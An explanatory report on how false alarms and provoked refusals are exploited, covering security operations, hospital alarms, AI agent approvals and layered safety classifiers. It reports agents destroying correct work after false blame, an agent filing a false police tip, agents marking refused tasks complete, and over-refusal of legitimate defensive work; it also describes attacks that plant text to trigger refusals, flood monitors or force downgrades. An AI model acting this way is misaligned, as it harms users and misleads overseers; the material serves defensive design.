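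An accusation can also lead an agent to damage work it has done correctly. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks in which a message wrongly blamed their finished work for a later problem. The agents couldn't check the claim themselves, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged its work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a website's valid security certificate after recognising that this would take the site's secure connection offline.

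A safeguard blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in to an accusation without evidence. It reduced the damage by 74% in tests on two models. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly. The results don't show whether the safeguard would also stop agents from fixing real faults.

### A false tip to the police

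An agent can also make a false report itself. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form, saying that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

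The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended action and says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Nobody is known to have provoked the tip, so it isn't an induced overreaction. But it shows that an agent with web access can make an accusation that no person decided to make. In earlier research tests, models had also tried to contact the police when users asked for something that might be illegal. The technology publisher O'Reilly knew of no such case outside research at the time. An attacker might get an agent to report its user by making the user appear to be committing a crime, but none of these tests measured how often that would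 work.

### Penalties for false accusers

Under section 512(f) of the DMCA, a US copyright law, victims can recover the resulting losses and legal costs from anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright. Google's suit over the T-shirt notices relied partly on this section.

Few victims have won such cases, mainly because they have to prove what the accuser believed. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that an accuser who sincerely believes a claim isn't liable, even if the belief is unreasonable. Lawsuits are also slow and may cost more than they recover. Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music in 2007 over the removal of a home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and the case wasn't settled until 2018. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, won about $25,000 in 2015 from a man in Britain who had used a false notice to remove a journalist's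 interview with him and who never appeared in court. A small T-shirt shop usually can't afford to sue just to deter false accusations, as a large company can.

Prosecutors may find other charges easier to prove than false reporting. Qibaa, the Instagram ban seller, was sentenced to three years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nevada, *Las Vegas Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison*). He had pleaded guilty to extortion, money laundering, stalking and sending threatening messages, but none of these charges was for filing false reports.

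The European Union leaves enforcement to the platforms. Article 23 of its Digital Services Act requires them, after a warning, to stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. They have to consider how many complaints were unfounded, what share of the total they made up, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, the person's intent. This protects honest people who make occasional mistakes, much like the scoring method in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation. Platforms also have to publish how many such suspensions they impose, but a low number could mean either that few people abuse the system or that the platform rarely looks for abuse.

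Article 23 does not compensate the victim, and the accuser only temporarily loses the ability to complain. It also works only if the platform recognises repeat accusers. The defendants in Google's lawsuit allegedly spread their notices across 65 accounts, with an average of 1,800 web addresses per account, and a suspension would have stopped only the accounts that Google had already linked to abuse.

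## What do floods of false alarms do to the people who answer them?

A flood of false alarms can fill the queue, so nobody reaches the real alarms in time. It can make people trust the alarms less, so they respond to real ones slowly or not at all. It can also lead someone to raise the alarm's threshold or switch it off. A full queue is enough for an attacker who only needs to go unnoticed for an afternoon, but a disabled alarm helps the attacker until someone turns it back on.

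### A full queue

Take the detector from the base-rate example, which raises 1,009 alarms a day, 9 of them real. Suppose its staff can review 1,200 alarms a day, so they normally see every one. An attacker then adds 10,000 false alarms. If staff choose at random which alarms to review, the share they see is

1,200 / 11,009 ≈ 11%

They find about one real case that day instead of nine, although they work as hard as before.

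The harm can continue after the flood ends. By the end of the day, 9,809 alarms are waiting. The team has spare capacity for 191 a day, so clearing the backlog would take more than seven weeks. If the team deletes the backlog instead, it also deletes about eight real alarms.

Hiring more people to review alerts is expensive. SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 alerts a day would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. At that pace, 1,200 alerts a day would take 25 analysts, and 11,009 would take about 229.

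Many teams fall behind on alerts even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports a survey of 300 people responsible for security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to alarms. They estimated that 46% of alerts were false positives and that 42% went uninvestigated. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes another survey, of 250 security professionals, in which an average of 28% of alerts went uninvestigated. 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. Microsoft and Prophet Security, the company behind the second survey, both sell products meant to lighten this workload.

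### Sorting the queue

Most teams sort alarms by apparent severity and start at the top, which can reduce the harm from a flood of false alarms or increase it. The table shows how many of the nine real alarms staff would reach on the day of the flood, assuming that the 1,000 ordinary false alarms rank below the real ones.

| How staff choose alarms | Real alarms reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 |
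| By severity, with the attacker's alarms below the real ones | 9 |
| By severity, with the attacker's alarms level with the real ones | 1.1 |
| By severity, with the attacker's alarms above the real ones | 0 |

Sorting doesn't have to be very accurate to work. Staff would still reach all nine real alarms even if a tenth of all the false ones ranked above them. But sorting fails when the attacker can make false alarms look serious. The forged packets that Patton and colleagues used against Snort could do this, because they matched the signatures of known attacks.

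Software can also combine alarms that have the same cause. If one trigger produced all 10,000 alarms, staff might see a single entry with the count beside it. The attacker would then have to vary the triggers, which takes more work.

Attackers can also defeat sorting by making a real attack look minor. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* points out that teams ignore low-severity alerts by design, so they never correct the ranking when they miss an attack there. Intezer sells software that investigates alerts, but its reasoning is sound. The size of the problem is less clear. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) estimates that an average organisation misses about 54 real threats a year this way, but describes this as 1% of 450,000 alerts, which would be 4,500.

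### What "99% false positives" means

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, who came from seven security operations centres. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Another practitioner said that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat, and a third said 50 in 200.

Most of the 99% were what analysts called "benign triggers", in which a rule matches what it was written to match but the activity is legitimate. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, which have no security event behind them. One customer sold a type of table whose name is also a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analyst who described this said they couldn't turn the rule off, even though it was a poor one.

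A benign trigger is a false positive in which the alert correctly matches its rule but the activity is harmless, so more accurate matching won't fix it. To recognize the activity as harmless, the team needs to know what the customer sells. Attackers can also exploit benign triggers by disguising an attack as something the staff dismiss every day.

Larger studies confirm that false positives are a burden. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), which a security vendor sponsored, 73% of respondents named them as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, used alert logs from a supercomputing centre. The centre's network produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, more than 60,000 a day on average. The centre had 227 reports of true attacks from two decades.

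Analysts may also dismiss an alarm correctly without understanding it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 staff at a working security operations centre, who judged alarms correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. Someone who dismisses familiar alarms out of habit will usually be right, but will miss an attack that imitates a familiar false alarm.

The 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target shows the harm that distrust of security tools can do. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's new detection software spotted the malware and that a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because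 false positives have made them distrust the tools. Nobody had flooded Target with alarms, and the idea that the Minneapolis team doubted this one is partly conjecture. But the disabled function would have stopped the malware even if nobody had read the alarm.

### False alarms and misses damage trust differently

People can trust an alarm in two ways. Compliance means responding when it sounds, and reliance means doing other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and missed threats reduce only reliance.

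Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students and published a journal version in 2007. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm to help them. The others had one of three alarms:

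- One was always right.
- One caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure.
- One never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

After a correct alarm, students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds to respond, and those with the alarm that missed failures took 0.37 seconds. Students who were used to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no alarm took to notice the same kind of failure.

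False alarms also reduced reliance. Even when the alarm was silent, students whose system was prone to false alarms tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Missed failures reduced reliance but not compliance. One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that a false alarm is obvious at once, but people may never notice a miss, so false alarms make the whole system seem unreliable.

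The groups were small, and interruptions alone may explain some of the difference, because the students with false alarms heard 72 alarms while those with misses heard 8. But the test was mild in that 56% of the alarms were real even in the group with false alarms, compared with less than 1% in the example of the 1,009 daily alarms.

### Alarms in hospitals

Intensive care units show how people cope with false alarms over years. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts the number of alarms at 150 to 400 per patient per day and says 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms are false. But *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false.

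Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a false alarm. A patient's oxygen level may dip for a few seconds and recover, so the alarm is valid but the nurse has nothing to do. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23% of intensive care alarms call for action. Valid alarms that need no action resemble the analysts' benign triggers and are just as tiring as alarms raised in error.

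Staff respond to false alarms by answering slowly, ignoring them or silencing them, according to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*. Some reset the alarm limits to values unsafe for the patient, as *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* notes. This can be more dangerous than a nurse's fatigue, because the next nurse on duty may not know the limits were changed.

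*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites the US Food and Drug Administration's figure of 566 alarm-related patient deaths. Alert fatigue may not have caused all of them, because "alarm-related" could also cover faulty or badly configured equipment.

### When people keep responding

People sometimes respond less to real warnings after false ones, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Research on tornado warnings is divided on whether this happens. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The analysis held other measured factors constant,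 but unmeasured differences between areas could still explain the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false tornado warnings in a respondent's county, which averaged about 87%, didn't predict whether they had taken protective action. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their guesses had no relation to their county's record. The surveys relied on people's own reports of what they had done, which may be less reliable than casualty records. But they suggest why the effect might be weak: someone who hears a warning and sees no tornado may assume that it passed a few miles away, and so keep trusting the forecasters.

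Air traffic controllers didn't seem to lose trust either. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 automatic warnings that two aircraft might come too close. At the five centres they studied, 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the warning came, presumably because they were already watching the aircraft on radar.

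Together, these studies suggest that false alarms do the most harm when people know that earlier alarms were false and can't quickly check the next one. Security analysts are often in this position, because they close each false alarm themselves and may need ten minutes or more to check a new one.

People who lose trust in an alarm may delay their response rather than ignore it. In Carnation, a town where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that next time she would wait and try to find out whether it was real. That delay would help an attacker who needs only a few minutes.

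### Repeated prompts and floods used as cover

In September 2022 an attacker got into the systems of the ride-hailing company Uber by wearing down a contractor. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password from criminals. The account also required approval through a second device, so each login attempt sent the contractor a request. This blocked the attacker at first, but after repeated attempts the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached several internal systems, including Slack messages. The attacker reportedly also contacted the contractor while posing as Uber's IT staff, so the repeated requests may not have been the only reason the contractor accepted.

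Someone really was trying to break in, so these requests weren't false positives. But repeated requests make a mistake more likely, much as repeated false complaints do for the moderators who review them. Someone who wrongly approves 5% of requests has about a 95% chance of approving at least one of 60.

Many services now make the user type a number shown on the login screen. A tired user can't do this by reflex, because the number appears on the attacker's screen. An attacker posing as IT staff could still read the number to the user.

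Attackers also use floods to hide real alarms. In email bombing, a criminal signs the victim up for thousands of newsletters so that a shop's notice about a fraudulent purchase gets lost in the inbox.

A flood can also occupy a security team. In 2011 Sony told the US Congress that someone had stolen data from its PlayStation Network while its staff were busy defending against denial-of-service attacks, and that the attacks might have delayed detection of the theft. Sony couldn't tell whether the attackers and the thieves were working together.

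Neither example involves a flood of false security alerts, although tools such as Stick could produce one as early as 2001. It is hard to prove that attackers have used such a flood successfully, because investigators would have to show that someone caused the alerts on purpose and that staff would otherwise have caught the real attack.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents have created a new kind of approval prompt. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company says people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that this became a problem within weeks of release.

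The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests. A better test would be to insert some harmful requests and count how many get approved, but Anthropic reports no such test.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. This could protect them from a flood of trivial requests, but it requires them to notice when the agent goes wrong.

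An attacker could exploit approval fatigue by planting text that leads an agent to ask for many harmless permissions and then a dangerous one. As with the Uber contractor, the attacker needs only one careless approval. Anthropic reduced the opportunity by confining the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without asking. This cut permission requests by 84%.

Anthropic also built a mode that approves safer actions automatically, which spares users many decisions. It catches about 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviour, such as an agent doing more than the user asked, but misses the rest.

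### Can AI sort the alarms?

An AI model can read far more alarms than a person can, so it could solve the problem of the full queue. Suppose a model reads all 11,009 alarms on the day of the flood and passes on 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. Staff would receive about 119, including eight or nine real ones, and could review them all in a morning.

In a survey of 500 security professionals reported in Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 98% said that AI reduces alert fatigue. Rapid7, which sells security software, commissioned the survey. In another survey, reported in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), 44% of respondents rated AI alone as highly effective at reducing threats, while 52% gave that rating to human analysts. These figures reflect opinions about ordinary use, so they are weak evidence of how well a model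 that sorts alerts performs when someone tries to mislead it.

An attacker can do that because alerts often contain text the attacker wrote, such as a file name, a web address or part of an email. Planted text could make false alarms look serious. In the example, staff can review only 1,200 alarms, so the queue would fill again once the model passed on about 12% of the attacker's 10,000. As with over-refusal, a low error rate on ordinary items is little reassurance against planted text. Such text could also make the model classify a real alarm as harmless.

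The attacker might instead make the model refuse to read an alert. If the system closes refused alerts (fails open), staff never see a real attack. If it sends every refused alert to a person (fails closed), the attacker can fill the queue by provoking refusals. The models that Campbell and colleagues studied often refused to analyse malware but never logs, so a model that sorts short log entries may be harder to provoke into refusing than one that also opens suspicious files.

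After a security exercise, Anthropic staff shared a working malicious prompt in an internal Slack channel to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's AI agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the discussion that would let them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An AI model that helps investigate an attack may likewise read the attacker's text several times, in the original alert and again in colleagues' notes about it.

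People could catch some of the sorting model's mistakes, but many organisations haven't decided who should check its work. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley warns of confident, well-formatted answers that nobody has the expertise to challenge. Analysts who see only the alarms the model passes on will also have little chance to notice the ones it wrongly closed.

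### Discrediting an AI monitor

Guardrails can alert people as well as block messages. A company might have a filter alert its analysts whenever it detects a suspected prompt injection. Schulz and Yeung, who developed the EchoGram technique, argue that attackers could use it to write harmless prompts that trigger the filter, flooding the analysts with false alarms.

Flooding reviewers with false alarms would be easier than using a trigger to block other people's requests, because the attacker's own messages would be enough to create alerts that someone may have to read. Anyone with access to a public chatbot could send such messages. The review team could block an account that sent thousands, so a careful attacker would spread them across many accounts.

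Schulz and Yeung showed only the first step of such an attack, that harmless prompts can trigger a filter. They didn't measure how analysts reacted to a flood of these alerts, and they describe no real attack of this kind. The claim that an attacker can discredit an AI monitor in practice is still based only on predictions like theirs and experience with other alarms.

Developers do loosen AI safeguards that block too much harmless work, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's biology filters. There is no sign that an attacker provoked those blocks. But an attacker who wanted a weaker filter could try to add to the complaints about blocked work, and the company would have to distinguish provoked false positives from the ones ordinary users encounter.

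## How can a safety mechanism be made harder to provoke?

The damage from a provoked refusal depends largely on what the surrounding software does next. Suppose a scanner checks new software packages and receives 10 malicious files a day, all containing text that makes it refuse. If the software treats a refusal as a pass, all 10 get through. If it treats a refusal as a block, none get through, but the attacker can make popular harmless packages unavailable by planting the same text in them. If it sends refused files to an independent check that catches 80% of malicious files, two get through, but this requires extra review.

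The table shows a day when the attacker also plants the text in 500 harmless packages. It assumes the independent check wrongly flags 2% of harmless files.

| Result of a refusal | Malicious files let through | Harmless packages blocked | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (fail-open) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Block (fail-closed) | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Independent check | 2 | 10 | 510 |

The independent check is the best compromise as long as it can keep up. If a person spent ten minutes on each file, 510 files would take 85 hours, so software has to do most of the checking. ESET warns that attackers may steer AI agents towards actions that need human review, to exploit the delay.

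If files are still waiting at the end of the day, the system must again either fail open and release them or fail closed and hold them back. Holding back a new version of a package usually does little harm because the old version still works, whereas nobody can undo the theft of a password. That favours failing closed. But the new version may be an urgent security fix, and delaying it would give attackers more time to exploit the old version.

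Security companies mostly recommend an independent check. Cohen says this can be static analysis (examining a program without running it), a sandbox or a person. ESET advises that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that missing output should trigger further checks. Both companies sell products or services that would do this work, but the arithmetic supports their advice.

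Software can easily miss a refusal. According to Anthropic, when a developer sends Claude a batch of requests, any request that Claude refuses still comes back labelled "succeeded". A file scanner that counted those labels would report that it had checked files Claude had refused to check. Campbell and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that work alone. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may give up and report the task as complete.

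### Treating the trigger as evidence

Cohen also advises treating the planted text as a warning sign, because an ordinary package has no reason to contain text written to manipulate an analyst's software. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis*, a blog post about the Hades packages, turns this advice into a procedure for refused files:

1. Record the file, the reason for the refusal and the lines that caused it.
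2. Send the file to static analysis and a sandbox without asking another language model.
3. If either finds suspicious behaviour, move the file to the front of the queue for human review.

The tools in the second step analyze what a program does, so text about weapons in a comment doesn't affect them. The Shai-Hulud file that Cohen examined had several suspicious features for them to detect. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't run, yet it ran a program during installation. It also executed a large scrambled string and required a tool called Bun for no apparent reason.

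Checks based on fixed rules can still be provoked. Patton and colleagues, for example, set off Snort with forged attacks. But an attacker needs a different trigger for each kind of check. The main drawback is that fixed rules are worse than language models at explaining unfamiliar or heavily scrambled code.

The planted text also becomes weaker evidence once attackers know that it counts against a file. Suppose it appears in 10 malicious files and one harmless file, perhaps a researcher's test. About 91% of files containing the text are then malicious. If an attacker adds it to one file in each of 500 harmless packages, the share drops to 10 in 511, or about 2%. The attacker may not need to control those packages, since many projects accept translations and test files from strangers. The text therefore justifies a closer look, but a system that blocks every file containing it is failing closed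 again.

### Keeping files apart from instructions

Marking a file as untrusted takes little effort but doesn't stop a separate guardrail from reacting to it, so the blog post proposes splitting the file instead. A parser, a program that recognises the parts of a programming language, separates the code from the comments. Conventional tools examine the code, and a language model reads the comments separately. If the model refuses to read the comments, the analysis of the code continues.

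This requires a parser for every language the scanner handles. Attackers can also move their text from comments into places the parser must treat as code, such as function names. Rao and colleagues' system for protecting programs already uses names that suggest weapons or malware.

Agents that read ordinary documents can use a similar separation. Anthropic describes having a second agent read untrusted material and pass only structured facts to the main agent. In the office with the shared folder, the second agent might return each file's title, date and main figures. The poisoned file would then leave one entry missing from the summary instead of stopping the whole summary.

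Anthropic warns that this arrangement creates a new weakness if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would the original text. An attacker who deceives the second agent then benefits from that trust. Anthropic also recommends checking web pages and other tool results before the main model reads them, and a small, fast model can do this. The check can keep a trigger away from the main model, but an attacker can try to provoke the small model too.

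### Removing poisoned text from memory

The sample program in Anthropic's instructions deletes the entire conversation after the first refusal so that planted text can't cause more refusals. This works, but it also lets an attacker erase an agent's work so far by planting a single paragraph.

Deleting only the poisoned item would be better, but Claude's refusal notice gives a category and an explanation and doesn't identify the item. Software could find it by resending the request with half of the documents, working out which half causes the refusal, and repeating the process on that half. With 64 documents this takes six rounds, because 2⁶ = 64. The method works if there is one poisoned document that triggers a refusal regardless of which other documents are included. Each test counts towards the customer's usage limits, even if Claude refuses it.

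Clearing the conversation doesn't help if the attacker's text is also in the agent's long-term memory or in a file that it reads at startup. Anthropic expects attackers to plant text there more often, because the agent reloads it every time it starts. Anthropic also expects startup checks to become more common. A startup check should quarantine a suspicious passage rather than delete it, because otherwise an attacker could use the check to remove true information from an agent's memory.

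### Milder responses and quick repair

A false alarm does less harm if the response is mild and easy to undo. Some of Anthropic's recent models hand many flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The user sees a notice and can switch back. Opus 5.5 blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

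The checks also cover files, search results and the model's memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. The chat application then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it. Developers who build on Claude have to turn switching on themselves. Once they do, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. This avoids repeated attempts that would probably fail, but it prolongs the effect of a single paragraph planted by an attacker.

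An attacker might want to trigger the switch to a weaker model if that model is easier to deceive. Attackers have long done something similar with encrypted connections, forcing two machines to fall back on older, weaker encryption.

The milder response also fails if the weaker model has reached its usage limit, because the customer then gets the original refusal. Anthropic therefore advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. An attacker who provokes far more refusals than that could use up the reserved capacity, and customers would be blocked again.

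Charging for refusals can also hurt the wrong person. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when Claude has written nothing, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. These include biology refusals, because the company has measured few false positives in that category. But if someone plants biology text in a file, the customer whose agent reads it pays for any refusal that results.

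A restriction meant for some users can cut off everyone when a company can't tell whom it applies to. On 12 June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, although it had an obvious interest in playing down the report. Nobody is known to have provoked the suspension on purpose.

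Services that act on accusations can make false ones more expensive, for example by requiring a refundable deposit. If the deposit were $5 per complaint, an attacker would risk $5,000 to send 1,000. It would also discourage people with little money from making genuine complaints. Weighting reports by the accuser's record, as Ye and Steinhardt did, avoids that problem but puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

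Quick appeals limit the damage from the false accusations that still succeed. Restoring a wrongly locked account in one day instead of ten cuts the lost time by 90%. Scammers can appeal too, so restoring every account automatically would help them. A service could reserve automatic restoration for long-established accounts and cases where a mistake would do little harm, and have people review the rest.

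### Requiring two filters to agree

Requiring a second signal before a safety mechanism acts can make it harder to provoke, but only if the two signals can fail separately. Suppose each of two filters wrongly flags 30% of an attacker's texts, and the system blocks a text only when both filters flag it. The attacker succeeds with 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of texts if the filters fail independently, but still with 30% if they always fail together.

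Requiring both filters to agree also lets more threats through. If the filters fail independently and each misses 10% of threats, both catch a threat only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the system misses 19%. The table compares this rule with some alternatives under the same assumption of independence.

| Rule for blocking | Texts that provoke a block | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 30% | 10% |
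| Both filters must flag | 9% | 19% |
| Either filter can flag | 51% | 1% |
| Two of three must flag | 21.6% | 2.8% |

Two out of three does better than one filter on both counts. But if all the filters fail together, every rule gives 30% and 10%, and the extra filters only add cost. Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. For two filters whose responses have a correlation of r, the chance of provoking both is

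p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the chance of provoking each one. With p at 30% and r at 0.5, the result is 19.5%, so a moderate correlation removes about half of the benefit.

Li and colleagues found that the same planted documents often made models from different companies refuse. A second model from another company may therefore give little protection against such documents. It would still help against the meaningless fragments that Zhang and colleagues found by automatic search, because those fragments seldom worked on unrelated models.

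Attackers can also keep trying. If the filters are independent, an attacker needs about 9 attempts for a 95% chance of provoking one filter and about 32 for the same chance of provoking both at once. The extra attempts help the defender if someone notices the failures. They offer little protection against an attacker who practices on a private copy, or who finds one trigger for each filter and puts both in the same document.

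### Layered classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The first version combined two classifiers, one that checked the user's input and another that checked Claude's output. In a test on 5,000 ordinary conversations, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

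The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, works in three steps:

1. A probe, a very simple classifier, monitors the model's activations. This costs almost nothing because the model has to calculate them anyway.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the user's request and the model's answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is above a threshold.

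The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only leads to a second check. The system was tested for a month in a shadow deployment, meaning that it processed ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but its verdicts didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the final design's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The paper's own comparison suggests a smaller improvement of about 32%, because the researchers' version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design's main advantages were its low compute use and its resistance to jailbreaks.

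Testers made about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, to get the final system to answer eight questions about weapons, and they found one serious vulnerability. This work tested for bypasses, and the 0.05% figure came from ordinary use, so neither measures how often an attacker could make the system block somebody else's harmless request.

Some features of the design might help against provoked blocks. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, which keeps a single alarming word from triggering it. The triggers that Zhang and colleagues found were only a few words long, so averaging should weaken them, but it would do little against a paragraph about weapons. Reading the request and the answer together could also help a classifier distinguish a report on malware from instructions for a weapon. But the classifiers of this type that Cunningham and colleagues describe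 first assess the request alone, so planted text could cause a block before there is an answer to read.

The two stages don't have to agree before the system blocks something. Each produces a score called a logit, which for a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), and the system adds them like this:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an 88% chance that an exchange is harmful, a score of about 2, and the second classifier gives 12%, a score of about −2. The final score is 0.2, or a 55% chance of harm. Whether that score blocks the exchange depends on the threshold, but a large error in one stage can outweigh the other stage's score.

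Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. This is encouraging for independent checks, but they measured the overlap on attempted jailbreaks. The stages might still respond alike to text designed to trigger them. An attacker could also target only the first stage. If every request triggered the probe, the second classifier would have about 18 times its normal workload.

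### Deliberate safety margins

Some false positives are intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it considers probably harmless, so that a small mistake or a minor jailbreak is less likely to let something dangerous through. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, Anthropic expected the model's safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

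A filter with a wide margin is probably easier to provoke, because an attacker only has to make a harmless request look slightly suspicious instead of clearly dangerous. Fixing bypasses can also make a filter easier to provoke. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

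Developers can sometimes narrow the margin by training the classifier to make finer distinctions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Before releasing the update, it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests. Raising the threshold alone would have made that check harder to pass.

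### Trusted access for professionals

Developers can also relax their filters for people who have shown that they need to discuss dangerous subjects. Many cybersecurity defenders have found that leading models often refuse their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which the company describes as based on identity and trust, reduces classifier refusals for defenders it has vetted.

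In August 2026, OpenAI expanded a related programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier removes the separate cybersecurity guardrails from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* acknowledges that these guardrails can block legitimate defensive work. The Red tier gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer advanced security requests. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they want to do.

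Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports OpenAI's figures for a set of sensitive requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its guardrails and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. So Sol's trained refusals blocked nearly all of these requests even without the guardrails. The figures don't show how much the Blue tier helps with malware analysis, one of its intended uses.

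Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology research. Verified users may have to accept an older model, since the cybersecurity programme doesn't include Opus 5.5. They also need to be approved before an emergency starts. Alex Goller, who works for the security company Illumio, told Infosecurity Magazine that responders at the AI company Hugging Face couldn't use leading models during an incident. He thinks the Blue tier fixes this problem.

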